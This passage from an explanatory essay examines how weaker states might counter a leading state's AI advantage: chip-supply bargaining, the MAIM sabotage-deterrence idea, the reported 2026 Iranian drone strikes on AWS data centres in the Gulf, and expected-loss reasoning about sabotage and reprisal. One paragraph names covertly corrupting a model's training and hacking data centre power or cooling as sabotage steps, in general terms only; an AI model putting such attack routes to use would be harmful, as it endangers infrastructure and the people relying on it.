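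States without large arsenals may have other kinds of leverage. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply the United States with chips and chipmaking equipment in return for access to its best AI, and threaten to supply China instead if the United States refuses. They might even demand kill switches on American data centres, to use if the United States broke the agreement. Forethought also recommends keeping a nuclear second-strike capability, which few of these countries have. A poor state with no chip industry couldn't make the same bargain, although it might offer minerals or military bases.

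### Sabotaging the leading state's AI

A weaker state could also attack the leading state's AI projects before they produce better weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state considering using AI to dominate others would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it might not try. This is deterrence by denial, because the threat is to stop the project from succeeding.

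The sabotage could begin with spying and secretly corrupting a model's training. If that failed, rivals might openly hack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would protect it from some of these attacks, but it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. The data centre would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

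Delaney breaks the theory into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones hold. He sees a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. This gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. These estimates are one researcher's judgements about a nuclear-armed great power. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attempt sabotage because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Weaker states may also have more reason than China for the same cause, but they have fewer ways to sabotage a rival.

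### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the Iran war began, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed targeting Amazon's facilities, and that the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

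The strikes damaged the data centers' buildings and power supply, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). About 60 services went down at first, 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported. The outages affected banks, payments, ride sharing and food delivery.

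Amazon divides each region into separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three groups in the Emirates at once, so backup plans designed for a single fire or power cut failed. Two months later, AWS said that both regions still could not support customers' applications. Full recovery could take nearly half a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

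A few drones therefore caused months of disruption, an impressive result for punishment. Even if Iran used twenty drones at $35,000 each, they cost only $700,000. The effect on the American lead in AI is much less clear. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, but the military has not said whether the strikes affected its operations. American forces struck thousands more targets in the following weeks. No public evidence shows that the damage delayed the training of any leading AI model.

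### Detection and reprisal

To sabotage a dangerous AI project in time, a weaker state would have to recognise it. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power lines, but not whether its computers are designing weapons or answering customers' questions. Pruet and colleagues warn that an important discovery made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for outsiders to detect. Spying on the developers might work better. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough to watch most AI companies, and North Korea's hackers have broken into well-defended organisations before.

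Even with good intelligence, a weaker state might not know when to attack. Delaney points out that AI progress has no obvious red line, so the leading state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. If the weaker state waited for certainty, it could act too late.

The weaker state would also have to reach its target. Iran's drones could hit data centres across the Gulf but not in the United States. Smuggled drones or a cyber attack might reach American data centres, but the AI developer could repair the damage or move its work to another site. A poor state would struggle to keep up such attacks for the months or years needed to close a large AI gap.

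A trailing state that sabotaged its opponent's AI would face reprisal. Pruet and colleagues argue that such a state has little reason to attack if its opponent's AI improves gradually, but much more if a sudden jump is about to give that opponent a decisive advantage. Suppose the trailing state values its independence and everything it owns at 100, and expects to lose 40 to reprisal if it commits sabotage. If the leading state's AI creates only a 10% chance that the trailing state will lose everything, the expected loss from waiting is 10, which is less than 40, so sabotage makes no sense.

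If a state has a 60% chance of losing everything, its expected loss from waiting is 60% of what it has. Sabotage with an 80% chance of removing the danger reduces the expected loss to about 47%, including damage from the reprisal, so the state should attack. If sabotage has only a 20% chance of success, the expected loss is about 69%, and the state should wait. Attacking and waiting carry the same expected loss when the success rate is about 44%. A great power with skilled hackers and long-range missiles might reach that rate. For most weak states, a single raid on a foreign data centre would fall far short of it, and the reprisal could destroy the weapons they were relying on for defence.
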